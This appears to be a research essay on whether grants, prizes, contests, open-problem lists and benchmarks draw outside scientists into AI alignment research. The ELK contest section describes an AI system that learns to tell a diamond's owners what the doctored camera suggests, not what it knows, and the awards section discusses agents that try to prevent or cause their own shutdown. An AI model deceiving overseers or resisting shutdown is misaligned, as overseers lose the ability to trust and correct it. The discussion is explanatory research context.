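Results from American energy research are more encouraging. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found that funded scientists moved closer to the topic of their grant than matched scientists did. They moved most under ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract newcomers to clean energy, and less under the National Science Foundation's general calls. So calls from a funder that sets out to recruit newcomers may do better than the average targeted call. But the funded scientists had chosen to apply, so selection could explain some of the difference.

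In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) studied Swedish grant calls and found that applicants moved toward a call's topic more than similar scientists who did not apply. Rejected applicants moved about as far as funded ones, which conflicts with Myers's finding that winners moved further than losers. Writing a proposal may itself have moved the applicants, or they may already have been heading that way. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated these explanations. If writing a proposal changes scientists' topics, a funder can move people it never pays, but if the applicants were already heading that way, the call has no effect on their direction.

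### Which grant terms make professors bolder

A funder that cannot afford Myers's price might hope to get more topic changes for the same money by adjusting the terms of its grants. To test this, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities. Each imagined receiving a grant to spend on any research they liked, with its size set at random between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. They then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

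The most popular choice, at 61%, was to expand existing projects. 53% would pursue riskier projects, 36% would work faster, 33% would take up projects less related to their current work, and 17% would make their work more accurate or reliable.

Larger grants did not make professors more willing to move away from their existing research. When the amount doubled, about 1.8 percentage points more of them would expand existing projects, and about 1.1 points fewer would try less related work. The decrease could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after Myers and Tham adjust for the number of effects they tested. They suggest that a new direction needs scarce inputs, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. A small grant pays for a first look at a new topic, but a large grant is easier to spend on a project that already has staff.

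Longer grants had no detectable effect on whether professors chose work less related to their own. They did make tenured professors more willing to take risks, though not untenured ones, who may face a tenure decision before a long grant produces results. This helps a recruiter indirectly at best, because a risky project can still be in the professor's own field. Professors also didn't value the extra time much, and on average would give up about $57,000 of a $780,000 grant for another year to spend the rest.

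The money in this survey was hypothetical, and only 3.3% of the professors contacted completed it, although those who did closely resembled the rest in funding and publications. The grant also wasn't tied to a topic, so we can infer little from the results about how professors would respond to a call for alignment proposals. The results are evidence against giving talented outsiders large, unrestricted grants in the hope that they move into the field. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

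### Theorists and computer scientists

Nobody has repeated Myers's calculation for mathematicians or computer scientists. The British and American studies outside medicine measured how far researchers moved, but not how much money it would have taken to move them further.

Myers's estimate does not show how much of the cost was equipment, so we can't use it to tell whether a theorist would be much cheaper. A complexity theorist who takes up alignment has no laboratory equipment to replace, and although experiments on large models need expensive computing, a funder can supply it directly, as the Alignment Project does. But a theorist still has to learn which questions matter in the new field and which approaches have already failed.

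Low equipment costs also make a grant less attractive. Myers measured the price in research funding, which is worth most to someone with a large laboratory to run. A mathematician who needs little more than time and a few students has less use for $4 million, and might turn down a sum that would persuade a virologist to change topic. In Myers and Tham's survey, professors whose work depended less on capital cared less about the size of a grant relative to its length, which suggests that longer, smaller grants would suit theorists better than biologists.

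The distance may also be smaller than it looks. Myers's algorithm compares topics. In biomedicine a new topic often means new materials and techniques, but in mathematics the same technique can apply to subjects that share almost no vocabulary. The algorithm would score Chen, the invented logician who went from pure logic to programs that read each other's code, as having moved a long way, but Chen might find the proofs familiar.

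If similarity matters as much to theorists as it did to biomedical scientists, a fund would gain more by describing alignment problems in terms close to theorists' existing work than by raising its grants. UK AISI does this with separate appeals to complexity theorists and economists. If a call is too close to what researchers already do, though, the fund may end up paying them to relabel that work.

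## How many newcomers funding programmes have brought in

Myers's price comes from small funding calls that competed with everything else a scientist might do. Two American programmes were more ambitious. In the mid-2010s the National Institute on Aging (NIA), which leads the NIH's work on Alzheimer's disease, began spending enough to change the prospects of a field. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) had instead required its grants to include outsiders, starting in 2009. Alignment funders have so far worked with much less money and over shorter periods.

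### Alzheimer's disease

Congress tripled the NIH's yearly budget for Alzheimer's and related dementias in three years, to $1.9 billion, Science (2018) reported. The budget has risen more than sevenfold over the past decade, according to *The Alzheimer's Association TrialMatch*, and the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, an advocacy group, now puts it above $3.9 billion a year.

Darren Baker, a molecular biologist at the Mayo Clinic, is Science's example of the newcomers NIH hoped to attract. He was finishing a postdoc on cancer and ageing, and his odds of winning an NCI grant to start his own laboratory were poor, while Alzheimer's research had money for exploratory work. Baker studied senescence, the ageing of individual cells, which nobody had yet linked to Alzheimer's. He gave a drug that kills senescent cells to mice engineered to develop an Alzheimer's-like illness, and they lost less memory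 than untreated mice. Those results helped him win his first independent NIH grant, from the NIA, and he now runs a six-person laboratory on senescence and Alzheimer's.

The money clearly affected which disease Baker chose. But he also gave up little by moving into the field. He had no laboratory to convert, needed a subject for his first grant anyway, and could keep working on senescence. A professor with fifteen years of cancer research and a full laboratory would have given up much more.

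Outsiders who wanted a full grant also lacked the early results that reviewers expect. The NIH called this lack of preliminary data a major barrier for researchers from other fields, and offered small grants aimed especially at junior investigators. It also issued a notice inviting scientists with existing awards on other subjects to apply for supplements that would add an Alzheimer's focus. Supplements are a cheap way to recruit established scientists, because the staff and equipment are already in place, but they can easily end up paying for existing work under a new label. The new work has to stay within the scope of the original award, so a laboratory might add a few Alzheimer's samples to a study of blood vessels and go back to its old subject when the supplement ends.

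The size of the budget doesn't show how many awardees were new to Alzheimer's research. Even a reliable percentage would need a baseline, since every field takes in some newcomers each year. If the number of awardees rose from 300 to 900 a year and a third were new both before and after the expansion, the share would be unchanged, but the number of newcomers would have risen from 100 to 300 a year. An analyst would also have to decide whether a scientist with a one-year supplement counts the same as Baker.

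It is even harder to establish whether the newcomers stayed. The nearest figure comes from a training course for people who run Alzheimer's trials. *Five years of the Institute on Methods and Protocols* reports that 77 of the 91 alumni who replied to a follow-up survey, or about 85%, were still in such careers. Another 57 did not reply, so the true figure could be anywhere from 52%, if all of them had left, to 91%, if all had stayed. People who take a specialised course have usually committed to the subject already, so even the high figure would be weak evidence that a cancer biologist who came for a grant would stay.

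Newcomers also stay only if the funding lasts. In its *Statement on the Cancellation of NIH Alzheimer’s Research Grants* (2026), Global Alzheimer's Platform urged Congress and the administration to restore funding for cancelled studies. Congress had increased the total Alzheimer's budget by $100 million that year, but that does little for a newcomer who loses the one grant that brought them into the field.

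The Alzheimer's expansion is therefore good evidence that a well-funded field can attract scientists at the start of their careers, but weak evidence about established scientists. The expansion also has no obvious comparison group, because the money reached the whole field at once.

### Physicists in cancer research

The NCI's Physical Sciences-Oncology Centers programme began with a complaint about grant panels. In *Status Report*, Nagahara (2013) told the institute's scientific advisers that physical scientists had a history of contributing advanced tools to cancer research, such as MRI scanners and proton beams, but had been less successful at winning grants to apply their concepts. He also warned that new ideas often take many years to become mainstream.

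The National Cancer Institute says its grant required each centre to have an investigator with a degree in the physical sciences working closely with a trained cancer biologist or clinical oncologist. The centres also had money set aside for risky ideas that came out of these collaborations.

NCI slides on the website of AAPM, a society of medical physicists, appear to show that eight of the twelve centre heads were receiving their first NCI award, and that for five of those eight it was their first from any part of the NIH. That is an unusually high share for such large grants. But a first NCI award is only a rough sign of a newcomer, since a physicist can work on cancer for years with other funding. Whatever the participants had done before, the programme did more than rename existing work. The slides also describe a joint experiment in which 20 laboratories at 17 institutions used 24 techniques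 to examine identical cells.

The NCI planned its evaluation unusually early. Within months of the programme's launch, *Attachment 2 PS-OC Evaluation Plan* (Zuckerman, 2010) set out a draft plan for judging its outcomes. Zuckerman worked at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, outside the NCI. By 2015 the plan had three phases. According to the NCI, an expert panel would review the design and early outcomes in the second phase, and a full evaluation would follow at least ten years after the programme started. The NCI also proposed to survey current and former trainees.

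A journal article on the evaluation appeared after four years. Basner, Theisz and colleagues (2013) developed ways to track how the centres' collaborations grew and what they produced, in *Measuring the evolution and output of cross-disciplinary collaborations*. Nagahara was among the 15 authors, so this was not an independent assessment. It also studied collaboration, which is different from changing fields, since a physicist can co-write cancer papers while the centre pays for them and stop when the funding ends.

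The NCI required the centres to include physical scientists, so their presence shows only that enough of them were willing to join. The test of recruitment is whether they kept working on cancer after the requirement no longer applied. The trainees may matter more here than the centre heads, because a doctoral student who learns physics and oncology together has no earlier field to return to.

### The first alignment grants

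In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave about $7 million to 37 projects on making AI safe and beneficial. Nearly 300 teams had applied, and most of the money came from Elon Musk. Some recipients, such as MIRI and a group of Oxford philosophers, already worked on the subject. Others were established computer scientists, including Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Russell founded a research centre on the problem a year later and became one of the field's best-known figures. But he had been warning about AI in public before the grants, so he is a poor example of someone they drew into the field.

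The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme followed in 2023, partly with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. It sought systems with machine-learned parts that researchers could show, with high confidence, to be safe. This goal suited people who already worked on control theory, robotics or the formal verification of software. Because their existing work was so close to it, they would be easy to attract but hard to tell from researchers who had only relabelled their work.

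OpenAI was more explicit about wanting beginners. Its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, offered $10 million in grants in December 2023 and told applicants they needed no experience in alignment. Jan Leike, who then co-led the team, reported that it had funded 50 of about 2,700 applications and that roughly half of the awards went to graduate students. The $10 million came to about $3,700 per application received. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, weeks after the awards, so the students it had recruited lost the group that had set their topic.

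These programmes found plenty of applicants, but selection effects make it hard to tell who entered the field because of the funding. It is hardest to tell for the students because, like Baker, they had to choose a subject anyway.

### The Alignment Project

The UK fund described earlier is the largest deliberate attempt to bring outsiders into alignment. It opened on 30 July 2025 and received over 800 applications from 466 institutions before closing to applicants six weeks later. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced 60 projects, and total funding had by then reached about £27 million. The institute says the backers now also include OpenAI and Microsoft.

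Far fewer than 466 institutions have an established alignment group, so many of the applications probably came from outside the field's usual centres. Those applicants were not necessarily new to alignment, since a lone specialist can work in any computer science department. UK AISI invited work in areas from complexity theory to cognitive science, which indicates whom it wanted to attract, but it has published no figure for how many grantees were new to alignment.

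Four Canadian projects give a glimpse of the winners. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes them:

- Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto will use game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together without supervision.
- Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta will build a statistical framework to test whether corrective training can be trusted as a safety mechanism.
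- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, will estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to observe, using standard statistical tools for rare events.
- Yonatan Kahn of Toronto will generate data from simulated high-energy physics, where the true answer is known, to test theories of how AI systems learn and improve with scale.

Jin, Kong and Jiang hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so they may be new to alignment but are not new to AI. Jiang's project applies a mature method to a safety question where people rarely use it, which is close to what advocates of well-posed problems hope for. Kahn's project comes from the most distant field, but its link to alignment is the loosest of the four. Better theories of how models learn could make models safer, but could equally help someone build more capable ones. Four projects are too few to represent all sixty, and their funder may have chosen differently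 from the other coalition members, since each could score applications by its own criteria.

Some of the fund's terms favour outsiders. Only shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal. Researchers at any university, company or non-profit in the world could apply, as could independent teams. Other terms are less favourable to outsiders. In *How to apply*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for a team with the necessary "expertise, experience, and track record". A cryptographer's record in cryptography might satisfy a panel, but an alignment specialist's record would satisfy it more easily. The institute also pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. A university can cover salaries until the money arrives, but an independent newcomer may struggle to.

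There is a reasonable case for funding specialists. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that scientists could do less influential research when targeted funding pulls them away from familiar areas. It endorses the advice of Gläser, a sociologist of science, to fund people who already work on a topic. That advice is hard to follow in alignment because so few people work on it, and many of them already work for companies.

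The short length of the grants is a bigger weakness. UK AISI expected most projects to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. A year is enough for an experienced researcher to finish a piece of work, but a professor from another field may spend much of it learning the literature and finding a postdoctoral researcher. A year is also too short to fund a whole doctorate. By contrast, a newcomer during the Alzheimer's expansion in 2016 could reasonably expect more money to be available in 2020.

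The institute has since closed applications and says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant schemes. A complexity theorist whose one-year project ends in 2027 therefore has no assured next grant in alignment, while their old field still has its usual funders.

Other calls fill part of the gap. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security, including cyber-attacks and misuse. UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* states that proposals should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Few funders state this condition so plainly, but applicants have a strong incentive to say they meet it. Under an earlier scheme, the institute had also selected 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures in places such as hospitals and energy grids,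 which is mostly a separate subject from alignment. In Canada, the four new grants brought CIFAR's safety research programme to sixteen projects. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research in 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million.

### What an application was worth

The Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. It received 800 applications, so an applicant had a 7.5% chance on average and could expect about £34,000 (roughly $45,000) in funding. Myers estimated that a typical biomedical scientist would want about $4 million in expected funding for a 30% change of topic. On the face of it, the Alignment Project offered around one-ninetieth of that amount.

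The comparison is much too harsh on the fund. Applicants do not have to change topic to apply. Most of the effort of switching comes only if they win, and the relevant figure is then the £450,000 grant, about a seventh of Myers's price. Unsuccessful applicants lose only the time they spent applying, and most of them never reached the full-proposal stage.

The odds also varied by applicant. If, for illustration, 160 applicants had reached the second stage, their chance of a grant would have been 37.5% and the expected value about £169,000. A well-known theorist with a promising idea could have expected from the start to reach that stage.

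The fund also didn't have to offer enough to persuade a typical scientist, since it needed only sixty projects from anywhere in the world. However, £450,000 is an average, and some awards are much smaller. The Canadian grants are worth 165,000 Canadian dollars (about £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year. The packages can also include computing credits, which don't help a mathematician who wants to hire a student.

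Even so, 800 applications at these funding levels mean that either moving into alignment costs these researchers far less than Myers's figure suggests, or most of them were not planning to move very far. The first would be excellent news for recruiters, but the number of applications is not enough to tell which is true.

### Finding out whether the money moved anyone

UK AISI already holds much of the information it would need to estimate how many newcomers its funding has brought in. It knows who applied and who reached the second stage, and its assessors had criteria for judging them. Grantees must submit a report on their findings, deliverables and overall impact at the end of a project. The published instructions do not require them to say what they will work on next, but their later papers would show this, as would those of the roughly 740 applicants who were not funded.

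Mancuso and Broström's study of Swedish grants offers a design to copy. Imagine that an analyst did the same for outsiders in the Alignment Project five years after their grants ended, and counted how many were publishing on alignment. These invented results would have very different meanings:

| Winners | Rejected finalists | Similar non-applicants | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 5% | The grants moved people |
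| 60% | 55% | 5% | The applicants were already heading for alignment, or writing a proposal moved them |
| 60% | 55% | 50% | Outsiders were moving into alignment with or without the fund |

The Swedish scientists best fit the middle row. UK AISI could test that row's two explanations by taking the expressions of interest close to the cut-off and choosing at random which ones go on to the four weeks with a research sponsor. If applicants who are chosen but don't get the grant still move into alignment more often than those who aren't chosen, then developing a proposal has an effect of its own and would be a cheap way to recruit.

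To count newcomers, an analyst would have to read everything the grantees publish. RoRI found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the same researchers' wider output shifted much less, and no more than under open grants. If UK AISI looked only at papers that acknowledge the Alignment Project, it would find alignment research in nearly all of them.

A count would also be fairer in the early 2030s than in 2027, when many projects will have only just finished. Madsen and Nielsen found that researchers drift back to their old subjects, so a count in 2027 would overstate how many newcomers stay.

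Sixty projects may still be too few for a clear answer. If 60% of 60 winners and 40% of 60 rejected finalists ended up in alignment, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 38. A gap of 10 points might well justify the money, but the analyst could not distinguish it from zero. Removing everyone who already worked on alignment would make the groups even smaller. Funders could get a firmer answer by pooling their records, provided they all note each applicant's previous work before making any awards.

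## Prizes, contests and lists of open problems

A grant pays researchers before they start, so the funder has to guess who will do good work, whereas a prize lets the funder judge the results first. A recognition prize honours completed work, and it may also raise the standing of the winner's topic and attract people who never expected to win anything. An inducement prize promises money to whoever solves a stated problem. A list of open problems may pay nobody, but it saves newcomers from having to find a first question in a field they don't yet know.

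### What happens to a topic after a prize

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) studied 405 prizes that were awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It linked each award to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gave 11,539 topics, or about four per award, so many of them were other subjects the winner had worked on rather than the discovery the committee meant to honour.

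The study compared each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown at the same rate for the previous ten years. It matched the topics on papers, citations, new entrants and the number of eminent scientists, among other things. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 37% more new entrants than the matched topics, 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists, and 55% more established researchers who kept publishing on the topic. For every 100 people who entered a matched topic, 137 entered a prizewinning one, of whom about 63 were beginners and the other 74 had already published on something else.

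Extra funding doesn't seem to explain the growth after a prize. Among 2,853 topics with NIH funding, grants stayed flat after the prize. Prize money had only a small association with later growth. Topics grew more when the prize honoured recent work. Uzzi told Physics World, in *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, that such a prize gives people a sense that a boom is coming.

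The prizes may not have caused the growth, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that they did. Suppose a new laboratory technique finally works, which leads a committee to honour its inventor and other scientists to take it up the following year. Those scientists would have come without the prize, but the comparison would make the prize appear to have attracted them, because the matched topics had no such advance. The pattern is also weak for any single topic, since only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches, and about half would have done so by chance.

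If the effect is real, a recognition prize mostly recruits people who see it awarded to others. An alignment prize would then need to impress mathematicians and economists who had no hope of winning it, and whether it did would depend on who awarded it.

### Medals for farm machinery

One of the longest records of inducement prizes comes from English farming. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England ran between 1839 and 1939, which drew 15,032 entries and led to 1,986 awards. The Society announced its prizes a year ahead and tested the machines, often on working farms. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn. The judges withheld the medal because none of the entries worked well enough. A year later they gave it to an improved machine from the American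 manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

Doubling the prize money for a type of machine brought in about 7% more entrants, whereas one extra medal brought in 12% more. Splitting the money into more prizes also worked better than making each prize larger. Entrants were very unlikely to be competing for the money, since the average prize was about a third of the price of one machine. They wanted the Society's approval, which they could use in advertisements.

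Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, because more entrants need not mean more invention. The Society might have favoured types of machine that inventors were already improving, which would make its prizes look more effective than they were. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a schedule fixed in advance. In those years, each extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents for that type of machine, and doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more. Some inventors may have held back a machine until its turn came, which would exaggerate the effect. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues detected no effect of the prizes on the number of patents.

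An alignment funder wants prizes to draw people from other fields, so it matters whether these prizes got inventors to change what they worked on. Economists treat such switching as a nuisance, because if a plough-maker turns to reapers to win a medal, the country may gain a reaper and lose a plough. During the rotation, 454 people entered more than once and 95 of them changed to another type of machine, but the prizes had no detectable effect on their odds of switching. In their 2011 working paper, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded that redirected effort could not explain the rise in patents. In the published version (2012), they allowed that it could explain part of the rise. Either way, the medals are better evidence that prizes make people work harder in a field than that prizes bring people into it.

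### Asking outsiders for questions

In 2010 Harvard Medical School ran a contest meant to bring in outsiders, on the question "What do we not know to cure Type 1 diabetes?" Entrants had to propose a question worth studying, but did not need to answer it or have a laboratory. *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School* (Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) reports that 163 people sent in 195 entries for a share of $30,000, and spent an average of 27 hours on them. The field was new to about 42% of entrants, and only 9% claimed intimate knowledge of it.

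The organisers removed duplicates and incomplete entries, and 142 Harvard faculty members scored the remaining 150 without knowing who wrote them. The twelve winners included a retired dentist, a geologist with diabetes, a college senior and a human resources professional. The entries differed from the field's usual work. When a librarian tagged them with standard medical subject headings, they shared about 208 headings with a random set of published diabetes papers, while two random sets of such papers shared about 306.

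The organisers then looked for scientists to research the winning questions. A computer program compared the questions with the publications of Harvard's medical faculty and identified more than 1,000 people with relevant expertise, many of them outside diabetes research. The organisers emailed them about grants of $150,000. Of the 31 teams that applied, 23 had a leader whom the program had identified, and 14 of those leaders had no significant background in type 1 diabetes. A conventional panel, weighted toward diabetes experts, funded seven teams, five of which had an outsider as leader or co-leader.

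About 2% of the scientists who got the email led a proposal, compared with about 0.055% of the pairings of a scientist and a call in Myers's study. The comparison favours Harvard because it emailed its own staff and had already picked those with suitable skills. But picking people that way was the point, and Myers's results support it. An alignment funder could likewise use publications to choose which complexity theorists or statisticians to email.

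Two things limit the comparison with alignment. About 46% of the people who proposed questions had type 1 diabetes or knew a relative or friend with it, so many of them cared about the problem before they heard of the contest. Harvard's scientists also already accepted that diabetes is a real disease. Guinan and colleagues designed the programme they describe, and they published their article while the seven teams were still at work, which was too early to show whether the outsiders stayed in diabetes research.

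### Alignment's own contests

An early contest, the AI Alignment Prize, accepted almost any good article on the subject. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a retrospective, reports that the four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and attributes the contest's decline to a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced in *AI Alignment Prize Round 4 Winners* that they were ending the contest because participation kept falling. Most winners seem to have been people who already worked on alignment or were able to give it their full attention.

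The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, had more success in 2022 with a narrower question: how to train an AI system to report what it knows. This problem is called "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond that its owners check through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a picture of it still on its pedestal. The system has worked out what happened, but if its training rewarded answers that people believed, it may have learned to tell the owners what they would conclude from the picture, that the diamond is still there.

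Contestants proposed training methods, and ARC looked for ways they could fail. Some suggested rewarding the system when its answers varied between situations that looked identical on camera, since an honest system would distinguish a safe diamond from a stolen one. ARC replied that a dishonest system could earn the same reward by varying its answers at random.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a method that overcame every objection ARC had already published, even if ARC could then think of a new one. An outsider could therefore check most of an idea before submitting it, which is rare in alignment. ARC also invited "dumb" questions and offered comments on rough outlines because it wanted people to understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

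The Alignment Research Center's contest received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. ARC was surprised by the number of good entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This makes the contest a modest source of new ideas but a more encouraging way to find recruits, since people outside ARC could retrace much of its thinking within a few weeks.

The AI Alignment Awards followed in 2023 with two problems. In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. The organisers said entrants needed no experience of AI safety and advertised prizes of up to $100,000. They received 118 submissions and gave seven main prizes, the largest $16,000.

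| Contest | What entrants supplied | Entries | Paid out | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard diabetes call, 2010 | A research question | 195 | $30,000 | $150 |
| AI Alignment Prize, last round, 2018 | An article on alignment | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK, 2022 | A training method | 197 | $274,000 | $1,400 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | A proposal on one of two problems | 118 | $66,000 | $560 |

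Contests cost little per entry, whereas the Alignment Project's grants came to about £34,000 per application. But a grant pays for months of someone's time, while a contest may get a few days of it, and most contestants are paid nothing. None of these contests drew nearly as many entrants as a scored competition can. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 1,455 teams in its competition, which is unconnected to the Alignment Research Center.

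The Alignment Awards were also poorly suited to winning over established academics. When the contest opened, machine-learning researchers complained that its four main judges had almost no first-author papers at the field's leading conferences. One thought that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look "fishy" to outsiders. The organisers replied that they had not designed the contest mainly for established researchers. That's a reasonable choice, but it gives up the recognition that made the Royal Agricultural Society's medals effective. A plough-maker could use the Society's medal in an advertisement, but a young mathematician would gain little by showing a hiring committee an award it had never heard of.

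### Who stayed

No one has published a follow-up of everyone who entered these contests, so the evidence comes from individual winners, and it is mixed.

Sam Marks is probably the best example in favour of contests. He was a doctoral student in mathematics when he won $20,000, the largest award listed in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, and he later did alignment research at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, another first-round winner, later joined ARC, but he had already been working on language models at OpenAI. Some entrants had close ties to the organisers. According to the same list, Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he had not sat on ARC's board.

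The Alignment Awards gave their top prize to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher. He proved that, under certain assumptions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He then looked for the assumption that would be safest to drop, and proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. He wrote in his entry that he intended to keep investigating, and he has since published more on the problem. Another prize went to a team that used language models to write tests of other language models. The team included Ethan Perez, who took no share of the money. He was an adviser to the contest, so it can hardly have recruited him.

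Winners are also the entrants most likely to stay, because they have just learned that they are good at the work. A follow-up could compare them with the 24 people or teams that received honourable mentions from ARC. Those entrants got $1,000, while winners got at least $5,000, but the two groups may not have differed much in ability, since ARC admits that its judgements were fuzzy and its standards shifted during the contest.

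### What Levine offers a mathematician

Levine's invitation to mathematicians offers no prize. It has a section for logicians and game theorists on how AI agents might cooperate, one for probabilists on what an agent's goals and beliefs are, one for algebraists on how a neural network represents a concept, and one for analysts and geometers on which solution training reaches when many fit the data. Each section explains why its subject matters for safety and describes at least one theorem.

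The first open problem concerns the two programs that cooperate once each can prove that the other will. In the original version they may search for that proof forever. A real program has to stop, say after checking every proof of up to *k* symbols. Logicians know that two copies of such a program will cooperate if *k* is large enough, but not how large it has to be. If a modest *k* is enough, this kind of cooperation might be practical for AI agents, but if no computer could search that far, the theorem has no direct use.

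A newcomer can start on this at several levels of difficulty. The hardest task is to find a general formula for how much longer the final proof can be than the argument that guarantees it exists. An easier one is to find a sufficient *k* for two copies of one program in one logical system. The easiest is to write two small programs, raise *k* step by step and record when they begin to cooperate.

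A logician could do all of this without thinking about AI risk. Proof lengths may not even be the relevant mathematics. In a rival approach, which its supporters consider more robust, each program runs the other's code instead of searching for proofs about it.

Levine has also set up a public repository of problems, which he announced in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. It contains more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas, generated by the AI models Claude and GPT while he was writing the paper. Using AI makes a long list easier to produce, but newcomers can infer less from a problem's inclusion. When a respected mathematician poses a problem, others can assume that someone with good judgement thought it was worth years of work. With a list written largely by AI, they can assume this only for the problems that Levine or another expert has examined closely. He calls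 the repository a work in progress and asks readers for corrections as well as solutions.

The paper dates from September 2026, so even a mathematician who started immediately would have had less than three months by early December. It is too early to tell whether people who solve one of the repository's problems go on to do more alignment work.

### Whether puzzles lead to the wider problem

The examples of Thornley and Marks do not settle the LessWrong participant's question of whether neat puzzles ever attracted people who would have ignored the general arguments. Thornley was at an Oxford institute where colleagues already wrote about existential risk, and Marks entered a contest that ARC publicised on forums for people interested in alignment. A well-stated problem seems to have given both of them a way to begin, but they probably already had some interest in the subject.

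Contestants also had to learn part of the wider argument in order to compete, because nobody could make progress on ELK without asking how an AI system might deceive the people training it. Levine's problem about proof lengths requires much less of a solver, which makes it easier for a logician to accept, but also easier to finish and leave behind.

Harvard's diabetes programme did attract scientists who had shown no sign of interest in the subject, but as well as listing questions, it matched them to people's skills, wrote to scientists individually and offered them grants. Levine could try the cheaper parts on a few hundred mathematicians by sending a random half of them a problem that fits their published work. Counting solutions would show whether the problems were attractive. To find out whether they led anyone to alignment, he would have to look for mathematicians who went on to a second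 safety question that was not on his list.

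## Benchmarks, shared data and cheaper tools

A mathematician who solves one of Levine's problems still needs somebody to check the answer and agree that it matters. A benchmark settles in advance how an answer will be checked and whether it matters. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a problem that specifies what to predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early example, the problem is to read handwritten digits and the metric is the share a program reads correctly.

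Suppose a statistician who has never worked on digit recognition tries a benchmark for it. She can learn from the metric what the field counts as success, which might otherwise take her years of going to conferences. She can download the images instead of paying people to collect and label them. If her method beats the top of the leaderboard, she has most of a publishable paper, because the comparison with earlier methods is already there. Nobody has to take her competence on trust, because her program was not trained on the evaluation set and its score means the same whether she is a professor or an unknown student. The Alignment Project, by contrast, asks applicants for a track record.

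A benchmark score is less reliable evidence of competence than it looks. *Position* (2026), a critique of how machine learning researchers judge work in their field, points out that changing the random numbers used to start a training run can shift a score by more than the improvement a paper reports. Which method scores highest also often depends on the test set. An unknown entrant who comes first by half a point may therefore just have been lucky, but halving the error rate is clearly a real improvement.

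### How scored tasks spread

In speech and language research, scored tasks became standard because the main funder insisted on them. American support for speech recognition shrank after 1969, when John Pierce of Bell Labs attacked it as a subject that produced demonstrations but little reliable knowledge. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began paying for it again, but now gave competing teams the same recordings and had the government's standards bureau score their results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that DARPA had the authority and money to make this arrangement, called the Common Task Framework, the norm in AI. Because DARPA paid the early teams to take part, their participation is poor evidence that a benchmark attracts people.

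Other scored tasks spread without a funder. In the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets on a public server, and machine-learning researchers began using them to rank their algorithms. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, traces the modern use of datasets as benchmarks to this collection. The most famous successor was the ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017 and tested how well programs could identify what was in a photograph.

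Entries to the ImageNet contest rose sharply only after 2012. The organisers counted 35 in 2010, 15 in 2011 and 29 in 2012, then 81 in 2013 and 123 in 2014. The photographs, the metric and the leaderboard had been there from the start, so they can't explain the jump by themselves. The difference was that a University of Toronto team had won the 2012 contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that result as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning. Deep learning's supporters founded their own conference, ICLR, in 2013.

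Many researchers had looked down on neural networks until then. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood began to change their minds, and that without such a benchmark the change might have come many years later. ImageNet let an unfashionable group show that its methods worked, and this success drew in others. Most of them probably already worked on vision or machine learning and changed their methods rather than their field.

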